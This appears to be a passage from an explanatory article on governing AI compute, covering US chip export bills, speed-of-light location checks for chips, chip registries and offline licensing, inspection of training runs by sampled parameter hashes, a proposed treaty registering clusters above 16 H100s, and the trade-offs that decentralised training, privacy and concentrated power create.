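In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put all three in the final defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. By then Nvidia had stopped selling its licensed H200s to China, though its weaker chips brought in $2.4 billion there in the quarter that ended in October.

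None of these measures depends on how the chips communicate once they are installed.

### Where is the chip now?

A licence covers the sale of a chip, but the buyer can move or resell it afterwards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

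The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law is enacted to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists what would count: regular inspections, regular statements from an American company that still controls the chips, or an electronic check of the chips' location. The department could also accept other methods.

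The electronic check uses the speed of light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip combines this number with a secret key that only it holds and sends back the result, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 1,000 km of fibre in that time, or 1,500 km in a vacuum, so the chip must be within that distance of the landmark. Using several landmarks can narrow down the area. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply, or none, is only a reason to investigate.

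Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. H100s already have secure hardware that could answer the landmarks' requests. The check would show which part of the world a chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is calculating.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. His account fits Brass and Aarne's analysis, though a check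 that works on one chip would still need more work to become a reliable system for millions.

The bill might also lead to a much weaker system. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the government could choose inspections instead of electronic checks, and that the bill requires only that inspections be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the problem of advance notice is familiar from nuclear inspections.

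The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would also seek help from people inside the trade by rewarding people who report smuggling. In May 2026 the Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced that the Senate had passed the bill, which still needed House approval.

### Registries and licences

Location checks work best with a registry that gives each chip an identity and records every owner from manufacture to disposal. Ansari rates this as feasible in the near term because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the relevant chips. A registry would also give regulators an upper limit for checking the compute that developers report.

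Offline licensing would go further by letting the authorities control a chip after its sale. The chip comes with a limited allowance of computation. To renew it, the owner must load a digitally signed licence, which the chip can check without an internet connection. In a version by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the work of 1,000, so a 90-day training run would take about 25 years.

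The need for many chips would help protect such a system. An expert laboratory might disable the mechanism on a single chip, but Ansari argues that doing so on thousands would be implausibly expensive even for a state. A design flaw or a compromised factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip at once. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering rather than ones that nobody could break into.

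Nobody has built a working prototype of the mechanism. One estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began now, that point would come between mid-2032 and late 2034. The chips already in use, equivalent to more than 20 million H100s, would lack the mechanism, and they are enough for over a hundred of the 161,000-chip runs. Their share of the total would shrink as new chips came into use.

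Controls on supply also become harder to apply over time. Ansari warns that chipmaking may spread to more companies and countries before the hardware is ready, leaving governments with fewer manufacturers they could require to install it.

### How could an inspector check a training run?

A location check or registry says little about what an owner has trained. In 2023 Shavit proposed a way to find out, which Ansari summarises. It works roughly as follows:

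1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters it is working on. It computes a short fingerprint of the snapshot, called a hash, and stores it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the snapshots and the order of the training data.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer must show that each fingerprint belongs to a run it has declared.
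5. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run and check that they lead from one snapshot to the next.

An inspector can start from a saved snapshot, as in a restart from a checkpoint, without redoing the training before it. Rerunning 100 of Llama 3's more than 900,000 steps would take about ten minutes on the original number of chips, or under three hours on 1,024.

Random sampling is powerful because frontier runs use so many chips. If an undeclared run uses a share $q$ of an owner's chips, the chance that a sample of $n$ chips includes at least one of them is

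$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If the run uses 10,000 out of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. If the run uses only 1,000, inspectors need to check 299 chips for the same chance. These sample sizes hold for any number of sites, as long as all the chips are in the registry.

The practical problems are harder. Inspectors need to see the developer's parameters and data, which are valuable secrets, so Shavit suggests running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides agree on. Rounding differences also make it difficult to reproduce a run exactly, and Meta's engineers managed it only after switching off several optimisations. Shavit leaves the design of secure and efficient checking methods to future research.

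Baker and colleagues (2025) consider agreements between states that might limit compute, require audits of large runs or forbid certain kinds of work. They propose combining security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff, including whistleblowers, so that each method can catch what another misses. If three independent checks would each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. Much of the technology for these checks has yet to be built.

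### A treaty that starts at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed an international agreement that would restrict training far below today's frontier. According to Rahman, it would have these rules:

- Countries would ban pretraining above $10^{24}$ FLOP and fine-tuning above $10^{23}$ FLOP.
- They would allow training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP but monitor them.
- Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and the authorities would monitor it.

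The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so an unregistered cluster couldn't do much training by itself.

This proposal barely relies on training needing tens of thousands of chips, because a run at the limit would need only about 320 H100s for 90 days. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and draw about 24 kW, too little for a satellite to detect. The authorities would have to know about nearly every advanced AI chip, including those in universities and small companies.

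Existing technology could support part of such a system. Ansari considers data center inspections ready for use, though they take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. The least developed mechanisms include those that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof of what a run involved.

### What low-communication training changes

Rules that apply to each site or cloud company separately can miss a training run that uses several. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training makes such runs considerably more feasible, although they are unsure how often anyone would try one. These runs would be hard to detect unless cloud companies shared information. If a network ever became fully decentralised, there would be no single operator that authorities could order to stop.

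Ansari's hardware taxonomy concludes that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It also cites a more sceptical argument by Mueller that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, and that governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic.

The main reply is that spreading a run across locations doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and may increase it. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' purchases. It could also have cloud companies compare records, so that they would still notice a customer who rented from several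 of them.

Part of their case has since weakened. They also expected the large fibre projects between sites to be easy to spot, but low-communication methods can work without new fibre. The article itself warns that reinforcement learning could remove some of the requirements that make training easy to monitor. The argument about ownership is stronger, and Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls on chips to stay relevant.

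The requirement limits the largest runs most, because very few organisations can get 100,000 advanced chips. Many more can get the 3,200 H100s that would reach the European threshold in 90 days. Rahman concludes that distributed training could let a determined developer get around current and proposed compute rules unless those rules also include measures to detect it, such as chip tracking.

### Cost, privacy and concentrated power

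The Townhall column objects to the new export bills on economic grounds. Its writer voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions. He fears that chip buyers will turn to China in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

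The comparison with satellites is partly right, because restrictions do give customers and rivals a reason to look elsewhere. But foreign companies could build good satellites, while a shortage of advanced memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. The number of chips shipped is also a poor measure of their combined computing power. In a model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari cites, very strict controls can speed up a rival's own development, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. The objection also applies more to bans on sales than to location checks, which would leave most customers free to buy.

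Monitoring can threaten privacy because computing records can reveal a company's plans or its customers' activities. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies could count chip-hours and give a warning when usage nears a legal threshold, without looking at anyone's code or data. This would protect privacy fairly well, but it relies on rough measurements. Proving which data or methods a developer used requires access to more sensitive information, and Ansari doesn't expect better engineering to entirely remove the conflict between verification and privacy.

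The power to withhold compute can also be abused. Established AI companies could shape licensing rules to keep out competitors, and a government could cut off people it dislikes. If chips needed regular permission to run, the few countries that make them would gain power over all the others. Ansari thinks many governments would find this unacceptable.

Petrie and colleagues suggest dividing the authority, so that certain operations could require approval from several governments and no single country could switch off another's chips. Nobody has worked out the details, including what would happen if a government refused to answer. Kryś and colleagues see decentralised training as another possible safeguard, because communities could build models that no company or state controls. But the lack of central control would also make dangerous training harder to stop.

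Governments can reduce the risk of abuse by applying their rules only to the largest developers. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP exempts almost every university and small company. A registry that starts at 16 H100s would be much harder to evade, but it would bring many of those organisations under surveillance.
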